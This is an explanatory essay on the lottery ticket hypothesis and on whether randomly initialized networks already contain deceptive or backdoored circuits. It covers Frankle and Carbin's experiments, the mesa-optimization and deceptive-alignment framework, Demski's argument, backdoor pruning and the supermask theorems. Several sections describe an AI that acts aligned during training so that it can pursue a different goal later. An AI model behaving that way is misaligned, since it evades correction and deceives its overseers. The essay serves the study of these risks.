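# The lottery ticket hypothesis in AI alignment arguments: does training select circuits that are already there?

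## What the lottery ticket hypothesis says, and what misaligned learned goals are

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks learn. Frankle and Carbin proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) after finding that a network with random starting values can contain a much smaller network that, trained by itself, becomes about as accurate as the whole. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, have gone beyond this result to suggest that training mostly picks out machinery that the random starting values already happened to contain. If so, a dangerous goal might be in the network before training, which would matter for the long-standing worry about AI systems acquiring goals of their own.

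A neural network uses layers of simple units called neurons to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training changes the weights, which start at random values called the network's initialization. Each training step scores the network's errors on a small batch of examples with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this on fresh batches is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

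Trained networks usually have far more weights than they need. Pruning sets some of them to zero, usually the ones that were already close to zero. Frankle and Carbin cite methods that remove over 90% of the weights without hurting accuracy. A mask is a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero, and a subnetwork is what remains after the mask is applied. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, so even a small network contains a huge number of subnetworks, nearly all of them useless.

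A circuit is narrower than a subnetwork, which any random mask can define. It is a set of connected neurons or weights that together compute a function a person can identify. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Arike, 2023) gives the example of the induction circuit in language models, which has two parts. One part marks each word with the word that came before it, and the other uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same continuation will follow. Neither part lowers the loss without the other.

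### The 2018 experiment

Frankle and Carbin began with a practical puzzle. If a network still works after losing nine tenths of its weights, why not train the remaining tenth from the start and save the computation? Researchers who had tried this got lower accuracy. They had kept the pruned structure but drawn new random weights for it, and Frankle and Carbin changed that one detail. Their procedure runs as follows:

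1. Draw random weights for a full network and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest trained weights to zero and record the mask.
4. Reset every surviving weight to the value it had in the saved copy, before any training.
5. Train this subnetwork alone, with the mask fixed, and compare it with the full network.
6. As a control, take the same mask, fill it with fresh random weights and train that as well.

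For most of the paper they repeated the second, third and fourth steps in rounds, because gradual pruning found smaller successful subnetworks than a single large cut did.

Their simplest case was a network of about 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They removed roughly 20% of the remaining weights in each round. The subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights left (about 56,000) learned fastest, reaching its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% earlier than the full network. Pruning also raised test accuracy, by just over 0.3 percentage points at most. With 3.6% of the weights left (fewer than 10,000), the subnetwork performed about as well as the full network, and with further pruning it did worse. Frankle and Carbin called subnetworks that match the full network "winning tickets", on the idea that their initial weights were a lucky draw.

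The control experiment supports describing the winning ticket as lucky. With about 21% of the weights remaining, the winning ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.51 times faster than the same structure with fresh random weights, and it was half a percentage point more accurate. So the result depends on the particular starting values, not just the mask.

However, networks with fresh weights also reached 100% accuracy on the training images as long as at least 5% of the weights remained, so the original starting weights weren't needed to fit the data on this task. They only made learning faster and somewhat improved performance on new images. The advantage was larger in small image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, where winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

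A winning ticket at initialization has not yet learned the task. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, which counts against the possibility they had considered, that these weights start close to their final values. The mask that identifies the ticket came from a network already trained on the data, not from inspecting the random network, and Frankle and Carbin suspected that the remaining structure encodes something about the task. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that in larger networks the weights have to be reset to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

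### Three claims that share a name

The hypothesis itself has an exact form. Write θ₀ for the random starting weights of the full network, and suppose that SGD brings this network to its lowest held-out loss at step j, with test accuracy a. A mask m has one entry per weight, either 0 or 1. Multiplying θ₀ by m, entry by entry, leaves some weights at their starting values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose that SGD, training only the weights that m keeps, brings this subnetwork to its lowest held-out loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis then holds that there is some m for which

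j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m has far fewer ones than the network has weights.

The hypothesis is that there exists a subnetwork that would perform well if trained alone. It implies nothing about what happens inside the full network during ordinary training. Raschka states it in the same modest way in the textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI*.

Frankle and Carbin then went further, offering an "untested conjecture" that SGD, when it trains the full network, "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a large network has more subnetworks and so more chances that one of them starts with good values. In their discussion they repeated that they had not shown this empirically.

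Other researchers made a third claim, called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. In the version Arike quotes, Ramanujan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs competitively with the trained network "without any training". The weights keep their random values, and the subnetwork is found only by choosing the mask.

| Claim | What exists before training | What SGD does in the full network |
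|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket hypothesis | A subnetwork that would learn the task well if trained alone | No claim |
| Lottery ticket conjecture | The same | Seeks out and trains such a subnetwork |
| Strong lottery ticket hypothesis | A subnetwork that already does the task well once the other weights are removed | No claim |

The strong hypothesis does not imply the conjecture, because a subnetwork can perform well in isolation and have no visible effect while it is still connected to the rest of the network. Flint (2021) explains in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that each neuron's output blends the outputs of every subnetwork that includes it, generally an exponentially large number, so no neuron in the full network has to output the good subnetwork's answer. The original hypothesis does not imply the conjecture either. SGD could build its solution out of all the weights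 at once, and pruning could afterwards find a subnetwork that would also have succeeded if trained alone.

Flint observes that writers in the research literature and on alignment forums tend to call the conjecture "the lottery ticket hypothesis", and he does so himself, which adds to the confusion. Arike argues against this usage. He points out that alignment writers who use the idea mostly rely on the conjecture. In his 2023 survey, he thought it still unclear whether the conjecture was true, but he regarded the evidence for the original hypothesis as fairly uncontroversial.

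### The paraphrase that spread

Much of the alignment discussion goes back to a short paraphrase in Kokotajlo (2020), *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, where he asked whether networks of many kinds would keep improving as they grew. He explained the lottery ticket hypothesis, "as I (vaguely) understand it", as the claim that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that is "already decent at the task", and that training reinforces that subnetwork while dampening all the others.

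Both halves go beyond the 2018 result. Frankle and Carbin's tickets were easy to train, but nobody had shown that they were decent at anything before training. A commenter, Jack R, made this point, noting that as far as he could tell the paper never tests a subnetwork that still has its random weights. The second half, about reinforcement and dampening, is the untested conjecture with added detail.

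Kokotajlo replied that later papers did show good performance without training, and he quoted several abstracts on the strong hypothesis. He supported the second half by pointing out that researchers find the ticket at initialization by rewinding the trained ticket to its starting weights. If the two were different, training would have had to destroy the first ticket and build another in exactly the same place, which he found implausible.

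Daniel Filan, another commenter, answered that he thought exactly this happens. Training takes a long time, he said, and the weights in a ticket change in response to all the other weights around them. He also pointed out that Kokotajlo had combined findings about two different subnetworks. In the original paper, the researchers get the ticket by rewinding, but it performs badly until they train it. In the later work, the untrained subnetwork performs well, but nobody obtained it by rewinding a trained one. Filan added that a subnetwork that was both rewound from a trained network and good before training would be fairly convincing evidence for the paraphrase, though he would still want to compare the weights. Kokotajlo accepted the correction and added a note to his post saying that his understanding had been "importantly wrong", or had at least gone importantly beyond the evidence.

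People kept using the paraphrase after it was corrected. Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, quoted it as an apt description, although he doubted its strongest forms. The topic page *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, gives much the same reading. The page, last edited in November 2021, defines the hypothesis as the claim that networks get most of their performance from subnetworks that are present at initialization and "approximate the final policy", and it credits this claim to Frankle and Carbin. A reader who starts there will wrongly believe that the 2018 experiment tested that claim.

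### Goals that training did not intend

Most of the vocabulary on the alignment side of the argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without doing any search.

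SGD is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and call what it optimizes the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and its goal is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good scores during training, rather than one somebody wrote down, and several goals may have scored equally well. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we would need to test it in a maze with a blue door to find out which.

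They find deceptive alignment especially concerning. In this case, a mesa-optimizer has a different goal from the one in training, understands what training rewards, and performs well because SGD would change it if it performed poorly. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five attempts. Training can modify it only after the first two attempts. If it goes to B at once, training rewrites its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times, and during training it behaves just like an agent that wants A.

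"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for a system to be deceptively aligned. Its goal must extend past the next update of its weights. It must have some model of the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. These are complex properties for a system to have, and lottery tickets entered the discussion because of the question of where they come from.

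Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a whole network running an optimization process, and they warn against picturing an agent inside the network. Describing deceptive circuits as present among many others in a random network departs from that definition.

### Selection and construction

A comment under Flint's review distinguishes two pictures of training. In the selection picture, initialization fixes a large stock of candidate functions, and SGD shifts weight toward those that fit the data and away from those that don't. In the construction picture, SGD builds a function piece by piece that wasn't available at the start. The comment gives Solomonoff induction as a pure case of selection. This idealized prediction method starts with every possible computer program and discards those that conflict with the data, so any deceptive program is present from the start. The comment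 contrasts this with biological evolution, which took a very long time to produce anything much like an agent.

If training builds circuits rather than selecting ones that already exist, deception takes time to develop. SGD adjusts each weight to improve performance given the current values of the other weights, so Hubinger and colleagues expect components that depend on little else to develop before components that depend on a lot. They also stress reachability, meaning that SGD will produce a mesa-optimizer only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. Developers would then have a period in which the model has a simple goal, or none, and doesn't understand its own training. They could test the model then and change its training before it developed the remaining components that deception requires.

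If training selects circuits that are already there, there may never be a period before deceptive circuits exist. The loss doesn't distinguish a deceptive function from an honest one when both give the right answers on every training example, so the outcome would depend on how many functions of each kind the initialization contained and how strongly it favoured them. Flint reports that Abram Demski suggested in 2021 that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that deceptive circuits are there from the beginning.

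Real training could well fall between the two, with SGD building a circuit from a rough component that was there by chance. Arike relays a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that, in the case of the induction circuit, a random network may happen to include a component that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier words. That is a poor substitute for the first half of the circuit, but it would make the second half slightly useful, and SGD could then sharpen both. Whether something as elaborate as a deceptive goal could form this way is a separate question, and the answer may well differ between a circuit that detects edges in an image and a system that plans.

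A claim that training selected some function, deceptive or otherwise, therefore has to show that the function was there at the start, that gradient descent could find it, and that training kept it. "There at the start" can mean different things, since finding a neuron that already responds correctly is very different from finding a mask that produces the right response by removing most of the network. One commenter under Wentworth's post compared the second kind of finding to the sculptor's remark that the statue is already inside the stone, which is true in a sense, although the cutting supplied everything that makes it that statue. Another commenter doubted that a function present at the start is necessarily easy for gradient descent to find, and SGD may not strengthen a function if the rest of the network masks its effect on the output. Training may also change the function. If Filan is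 right about how far a ticket's weights shift in response to their neighbours, the same connections could hold one function at the start of training and a quite different one at the end.

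## The argument that untrained networks already contain deceptive circuits

Hubinger and Kokotajlo had both written about the lottery ticket hypothesis on the alignment forums before Abram Demski connected it with deception in 2021. Hubinger used it to explain why very large networks do well on new data, and Kokotajlo used it to ask whether networks would keep improving with size. Both treated a network as a collection of candidates that training picks from, and the argument about deception relies on the same view.

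### Double descent and scaling

In 2019 Hubinger wrote about double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, rises to a peak around the size at which the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. In a passage that *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes, he guessed that a network at the peak has to use all its weights to fit the data, whereas in a larger network SGD can concentrate on the winning tickets and ignore the rest. He cared about this because whatever steers SGD towards one of many networks that fit the data equally well might also steer it towards a mesa-optimizer. He called his explanation of double descent speculation, and Arike points out that it depends on the lottery ticket conjecture, not just the hypothesis.

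Kokotajlo's question about scaling is based on the idea that a larger network contains more subnetworks, so the best of them should be better. Demski replied that this depends on the distribution of ticket quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand tickets lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9, so having a thousand times more tickets improves the best one modestly. If the distribution has a long tail, with a few tickets far better than the rest, the same increase could make the best ticket dozens of times better.

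Arike also relays a point from a commenter, dsj, that the number of tickets grows exponentially with the size of the network. If ticket quality follows a bell curve, the best of n tickets lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. A network of N weights has 2^N subnetworks, so if these were independent draws, the best one would improve in proportion to √N. In fact, they overlap heavily. Arike adds that people usually build larger networks for harder tasks, so it also matters how quickly the smallest ticket that can do the task grows as the task gets harder.

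*A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) tested a related idea by training two-layer networks of different widths to square a number. With one common type of neuron, the loss at first fell as the inverse fourth power of the width, as an existing theory predicts, but the decline soon slowed until doubling the width only halved the loss. With another type, the loss fell at the slower rate throughout. Based on the internals of individual networks and statistical comparisons of many, the paper attributes the slower rate to networks combining the outputs of their tickets, whose number grows in proportion to the width. Averaging n independent errors cuts the mean squared error to 1/n of that of a single error, which would give the slower rate.

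These tickets are parts of trained networks, so the result doesn't show whether they existed before training. It does suggest that a network can use many tickets at once instead of a single winning one, which matters for one of the replies to Demski.

### Demski's argument

In April 2021 Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that deception is in the network from the beginning. Reconstructed in steps from the post and the discussion under it, the argument goes as follows:

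1. Developers train a randomly initialized network under some training regime, T.
2. Someone clever enough could design a different regime, T′, which would train the same network to do the same thing, or nearly the same thing, on T's examples and to behave malignly on some other inputs.
3. T′ would work because the network contains a suitable ticket. The network starts with the same weights whichever regime the developers choose, so that ticket is also there when they train on T.
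4. On T's examples this ticket scores as well as the others, so nothing in the loss counts against it.

Training on T could therefore select the malign ticket, and the developers would notice nothing until the network received one of the other inputs. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. Demski considers this the main reason to worry about deception.

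The best supported part of the argument is that T′ exists. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes research on backdoors, in which an attacker produces a model that matches the original except on a particular input.

However, a backdoored model doesn't need a goal or any understanding of its own training. It could be an ordinary image classifier that mislabels any picture with a yellow square in the corner. "Risks from Learned Optimization" requires much more than this for deceptive alignment. The post's claim also varies in strength, from deceptive "agents" in random networks in the opening summary to deceptive "circuits" in the later section. The steps above don't support either word very well, because they only establish that there is a function that gives bad outputs on some inputs.

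Demski is relaxed about this because he thinks the standard definitions are stronger than they need to be, as he argues in much of his post. He contrasts systems that search for plans with systems that steer towards an outcome by simpler means, as a thermostat does, or by having memorized effective actions. If the two are equally effective, he argues, they are equally worrying. That is reasonable as a point about harm, but it makes the argument about tickets easier to accept only by lowering the standard for what a ticket must do. A memorized bad response to one trigger falls far short of a system that works out when it's safe to misbehave.

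Demski devised the argument as an objection to one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. He didn't believe the conclusion at first, and thought a hypothesis with such a silly consequence was probably wrong. It seemed to him that the mere existence of T′ was no reason to expect a treacherous turn from training on T, though he was no longer sure by the time he published the argument.

### What it would do to basin arguments

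Some proposals for avoiding deception resemble a proof by induction. The developers begin with a network that isn't deceptive and train it by a method that never turns a non-deceptive network into a deceptive one, so the network they end up with isn't deceptive either. Writers on alignment often picture this as a basin, a region in the space of possible networks that training doesn't leave. One well-known version is the "basin of corrigibility", where a corrigible system is one that lets its developers correct it. Writing θ₀ for the initial weights and θₜ for the weights after t training steps, the argument needs two claims:

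- Base case: the network with weights θ₀ isn't deceptive.
- Inductive step: if the network with weights θₜ isn't deceptive, neither is the one with weights θₜ₊₁.

Demski complained that most proposals address the inductive step and take the base case for granted, perhaps because nobody expects random weights to be actively deceptive. The inductive step often depends on the base case, too. Suppose the developers ask the network to explain its behaviour, and they correct whatever looks wrong in the explanations. That may work well unless the network has a reason to mislead them.

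Demski sharpened the problem in the comments with what he called the ensemble learning hypothesis. On this view, a big network is a large ensemble of hypotheses, and learning sorts through them to find a good one. A network big enough to learn either honest or deceptive behaviour would then start out with both among its hypotheses, so developers couldn't use a training method that only works on a network with no deception in it. He admitted that this version was "a bit sloppy".

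The word "deceptive" is used loosely here. The base case, that an untrained network is not deceptive, is true in the ordinary sense, because a network with random weights produces more or less meaningless outputs and has no goal to hide. Demski doubts the stronger claim that the network contains no part that training could later strengthen until the whole network is deceptive. To answer him, the inductive step of a basin argument must also address parts of networks.

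Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubted that the argument rules out basins. As he read it, there is no way back once the deceptive ticket has won by enough. Hubinger often makes the same point about deceptive models in general, and the usual response is to keep a buffer between the model and the deceptive region.

For Shimi, the crux was how much deception a network needs before it can defeat the training method. The standard argument that SGD reinforces deception applies to models that are already good at it, because making a good deceiver less deceptive would raise its loss. But a small update could make a slightly deceptive network less deceptive and also lower its loss. He compared this to friends who are such terrible liars that lying isn't worth it, even when they'd like to. Demski agreed, but replied that training methods will differ in how much deception they can tolerate,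 so anyone who makes a basin argument has to address the question.

I̶n̶ other words, Shimi's reply works if deception starts out weak and has to improve gradually.

The argument depends on what a ticket is. If tickets are finished functions, the one that T′ would find is fully competent from the start but has little influence on the network's output, so it never goes through an incompetent stage in which training could correct it.

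### Whether the malign ticket is there before training

A comment under *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, apparently by Wentworth, contrasts selection with construction. It describes selection as a family of hypotheses that differ in what counts as a ticket. The tickets may be subnetworks, the programs of Solomonoff induction or, in Wentworth's tangent space version, functions that have little to do with subnetworks.

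For any member of this family, step 3 of Demski's argument follows from elementary set theory. Write H for the space of models fixed at initialization and H(T) for the models in it that fit T. Suppose T′ consists of T's examples plus some extra examples E that call for malign answers. A model fits T′ only if it fits both, so

H(T′) = H(T) ∩ H(E), which is a subset of H(T).

If T′ succeeds, H(T′) has at least one member, and that member also belongs to H(T). Take the 1,024 possible ways of answering yes or no to ten questions. If T fixes the answers to eight of them, four ways remain. If T′ also fixes the ninth answer, two remain, and both were among the four. (Where T′ reproduces the behaviour on T only approximately, its ticket may fit T slightly worse than the others, and the loss could then tell them apart.)

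This argument works equally well for any behaviour on inputs outside T. For example, H(T) also contains models that answer new questions at random. In a later forum dispute about models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, one critic made a similar objection. People can also deliberately train networks to do well in training and badly on new data, and by the same reasoning we should expect ordinary training to produce such networks. It usually doesn't, so we can't infer from a ticket's existence how likely training is to end with it.

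In Solomonoff induction, a malign program can be present from the start and still be almost irrelevant. A program of length ℓ bits has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. If a malign program is a copy of a benign one with an added exception that takes 20 bits to write, it has about a millionth of the benign program's weight. Both programs fit the training data, so the data never changes this ratio.

A full deceptive agent might not be a benign program with an exception added, though. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, reports that Hubinger persuaded him that, if simplicity alone decides the outcome, a deceptive agent may be simpler than one that has the whole training objective written into it. On this argument, the deceptive agent can have an arbitrary simple goal and work out for itself that it should perform well in training. Whether deceptive solutions are more common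 is a separate dispute.

Kokotajlo replied to step 3 that the ticket might not be deceptive until T′ makes it so. He compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could condition you to kill people when you hear a certain codeword and to behave normally otherwise. The "ticket" that makes this possible is already inside you, but the ticket is just you, and nobody has brainwashed you. Demski accepted that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the worry. He thought it fit the tangent space version less well, because there the tickets are functions rather than material for training.

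| Version | What initialization provides | Is the T′ ticket malign before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | Subnetworks that train well | No, T′ has to train it into something malign |
| Strong hypothesis | Subnetworks that perform well once someone removes the other weights | Possibly, but only after the removal |
| Ensemble learning and other pure selection versions | Finished models with different weights | Yes, if T′ can succeed |
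| Construction | Raw material | No |

Kokotajlo's reply seems right for the tickets Frankle and Carbin actually found.

 

The strong hypothesis is the harder case, because under it a subnetwork may compute a malign function even if its weights are never trained. One reader of Flint's summary of the post observed that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, since anyone who viewed the rock as a giant mixture of computations could surely pick some out.

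A coauthor of "Risks from Learned Optimization" later made a similar point about lottery tickets in general. The existence of a good pruning doesn't mean that every possible pruning is active at initialization, just as the existence of a complete graph doesn't mean that every possible subgraph is active. On this view, the results show that pruning is a powerful way to train a network and that there are a great many ways to prune one. The other person in the exchange, who thinks of large networks as exploring many sub-models in parallel, didn't defend the idea that the sub-models are active at the start and said that training creates them. So someone can favor the ensemble picture and still hold that training creates the sub-models, in which case step 3 fails.

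### Whether training would keep the malign ticket

Kokotajlo's other objection, to step 4, applies even if the malign ticket is there. He suggested that the deceptive ticket may score as well as the rest on T and still lose because benign tickets outnumber it, so the network as a whole behaves well. Demski called this a potentially fine way to establish the base case, provided the mathematics works out for the particular basin argument.

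How much a benign majority reduces the risk depends on what training does with the tickets that fit. Suppose one in a thousand of them is malign. If training picks a single ticket at random, about one trained network in a thousand will be malign, which is a small risk for one network but a considerable one for an industry that trains many. If the trained network averages its tickets, as the networks that learned to square numbers appear to, malign tickets make up a tenth of a percent of the average in every network. The benign tickets then outweigh them, provided that the benign ones agree with one another on the inputs where the malign ones misbehave, and that the malign ones don't produce unusually large outputs. If most tickets were malign, averaging would be worse than picking one at random.

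There is also some evidence against the assumption that a malign ticket scores as well as the others. *Quarantine* (Chen, 2022) pruned image classifiers to look for backdoors, and found that backdoor features survive pruning better than ordinary features do. Pruning produced a "winning Trojan lottery ticket", a subnetwork that keeps nearly all the information about the backdoor but does no better than chance on clean images. In these networks, the part that carries the backdoor can therefore be separated from the part that classifies clean images. The backdoor had already been trained in, so the result shows something about the structure of malign behaviour but very little about random networks.

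If malign tickets generally look like this, step 4 needs restating. A subnetwork that performs at chance on T's examples is a poor candidate if training selects whole tickets by their scores, but it might survive alongside a subnetwork that does the ordinary work. Suppose the network's output on an input x is f(x) + c·g(x), where f does the ordinary work, g is the backdoor and c is the strength of the connection between g and the output. If g(x) is zero on every example in T, changing c has no effect on the loss. The gradient with respect to c is then zero and SGD leaves c unchanged, so training on T would neither strengthen nor remove the backdoor.

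That is a fairly special case. A random circuit is unlikely to be inactive on all of T's examples yet well organized when a trigger appears, and SGD would probably change the weights inside g if g shared any of them with f. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. So g would have to work by chance at initialization and then survive training intact, and nothing in Demski's argument makes that likely.

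### Removing dangerous circuits before training

The idea soon appeared outside the discussion of basin arguments. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), from the alignment company Conjecture, summarized conversations among researchers who try to reverse-engineer what networks compute. Under the heading of lottery tickets, it noted that networks might contain dangerous circuits at initialization and asked whether there is a safe way to remove them, perhaps without ever running the network.

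Kirk replied that this was "a bit of a non-sequitur". He guessed Conjecture had made the connection because finding a lottery ticket involves removing parts of a network at the start of training. But researchers only know which parts to remove once they have fully trained the network. He thought the hypothesis might help interpretability in more modest ways. If sparse tickets perform as well as full networks, they may be easier to understand, and their existence may be evidence about which circuits are likely to emerge in training.

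Kirk is right that under the original hypothesis there is nothing to remove, since a ticket that could learn something dangerous could presumably learn something useful too. Under the pure selection versions, Conjecture would have something to remove, but it would be hard to identify. Demski's malign ticket is defined to match a benign one on all of T's examples, so the developers would have to recognize it from its behaviour on inputs they hadn't thought of.

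Deleting weights blindly wouldn't help much either. Deleting one weight from a network of N weights destroys the half of its subnetworks that use that weight and leaves the other 2^(N−1). It destroys useful and dangerous subnetworks indiscriminately, and a surviving subnetwork with a slightly different set of weights may compute nearly the same malign function as a destroyed one.

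## Theorems and pruning experiments on untrained networks

In 2019 two research groups got networks with random weights to classify images well by deleting connections and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Within a year, theorists had proved that this method works for roughly any task a smaller network can do, provided the random network is large enough. These results are the main evidence that useful circuits exist before training, and Kokotajlo relied on them to defend his paraphrase.

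### Supermasks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) investigated why winning tickets train so well. They repeated Frankle and Carbin's procedure on the same kinds of network, one for MNIST and three for CIFAR10, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

Tickets trained worse when the researchers gave them new random starting weights, shuffled the original weights within each layer, or replaced them with constants of one size. All three changes did much less harm if every weight kept its original sign. The sign was the part of each starting weight that mattered, since even a ticket whose weights in each layer all had the same size trained about as well as the original if the signs were right.

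They then froze the deleted weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, and tickets generally did worse. They suspected that zero works well because the weights that end up small, and so get deleted, were mostly moving towards zero during training. To test this, they set deleted weights to zero only if they had moved towards zero, and froze the rest at their starting values. These tickets did as well as the originals under light pruning and better under heavy pruning. Zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random worked less well, and zeroing the ones that had moved away from zero was worse still. Zhou and colleagues therefore say that "masking is training", because deleting a weight tends to move it where training would have moved it.

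If that's right, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance, and a random mask doesn't help. When Zhou and colleagues applied the mask from a trained network to the random starting weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. They called a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask. A better supermask, which kept only the weights that were large after training and had the same sign as at the start, reached about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR10.

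Filan had told Kokotajlo that a rewound ticket that was already good before training would be fairly convincing evidence. The subnetwork with 40% accuracy is a rewound ticket, because Zhou and colleagues chose its mask using Frankle and Carbin's rule. It beats chance before training but still gets six digits in ten wrong. Even the 80% mask has an error of 20%, and Flint points out in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that linear classification, a much simpler method, has an error of 12%.

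Much better masks exist, but finding them takes training. Zhou and colleagues gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, sampled masks from these probabilities, and used SGD to adjust the probabilities while the weights stayed at their random values. They also tried scaling up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

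| Network | Best mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR10, two convolutional layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR10, four convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR10, six convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

### Larger networks

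Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, thought that drawing masks at random was holding the method back. A large network almost never gets the same mask twice, even if the probabilities stay fixed, so the gradient estimates are noisy. Their own method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses only the top k percent of weights in each layer. Take a weight w on the connection from neuron u to neuron v. After each batch of images, the method updates the weight's score s by the rule

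s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w,

where L is the loss, I is the total input to v, Z is the output of u and α sets the size of the step. The product after α estimates how much the connection's contribution raises or lowers the loss. A connection that would lower the loss gains score, so it can return to the subnetwork after the method has dropped it. Ordinary SGD would change the weight itself by −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z. The two procedures therefore learn from the same gradient signal, computed on the same labelled images, and differ in what they adjust.

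On CIFAR10, the subnetworks did best when they kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. When nearly all the weights are kept, the output is random. In a wide enough six-layer network, an untrained subnetwork with half of the random weights was as accurate as the full network after ordinary training. Extra width helped even when the number of weights kept was fixed, so the improvement came from having more masks to choose from.

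The hardest test was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues pruned an untrained Wide ResNet-50 from 69 million random weights to 20.6 million. The pruned network classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as ResNet-34, a smaller standard network with 21.8 million trained weights. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% after ordinary training. Their best result used random weights that differed only in sign within each layer. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the same method reached about 68%.

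### How large a random network has to be

Ramanujan and colleagues also gave an informal reason to expect such subnetworks. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of having weights close enough to those of a good trained network. With S subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows. This reasoning doesn't establish how large the network must be, and for a realistic network the required size could have been absurdly large.

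*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first bound. The target is a network with l layers, each d neurons wide, and with weights that aren't too large. Its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The paper proved that a random network with 2l layers and enough width very probably contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every input within a bounded range. The number of layers doubles because the proof replaces each connection in the target with paths through extra neurons. With enough extra neurons, a few will happen to have weights close to the ones the target needs, and the mask keeps those and deletes the rest.

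The required width is polynomial in the size of the target, but the polynomial is very large. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, give an example with ten layers of 100 neurons, an error of at most 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure. Malach and colleagues' bound requires about 2 × 10^15 extra neurons per target weight in this example. Orseau and colleagues reduced this to 630 by building each target weight from several random ones, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters, eighths and so on. They used a distribution of random weights in which small values are very common, so that there would be enough small pieces.

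Even 630 extra neurons per target weight requires a very large random network. The target in the example has about 100,000 weights, with 10,000 in each layer, so the random network has 6.3 million extra neurons per layer. Each of these has 200 connections, which brings the total to about 12.6 billion weights.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this excess by using the same random weights for many target weights. The proof also works when the random weights are drawn from ordinary distributions, including the uniform and normal distributions. In the table below, δ is the probability of failure, and the widths leave out constants and some smaller factors.

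| Theorem | Distribution of the random weights | Width that the random network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Uniform | d⁵l²/ε² |
| Orseau and colleagues | Weighted heavily towards small values | d² log(dl/ε) |
| Pensia and colleagues | Uniform, bell curve and many others | d log(dl/min(ε, δ)) |

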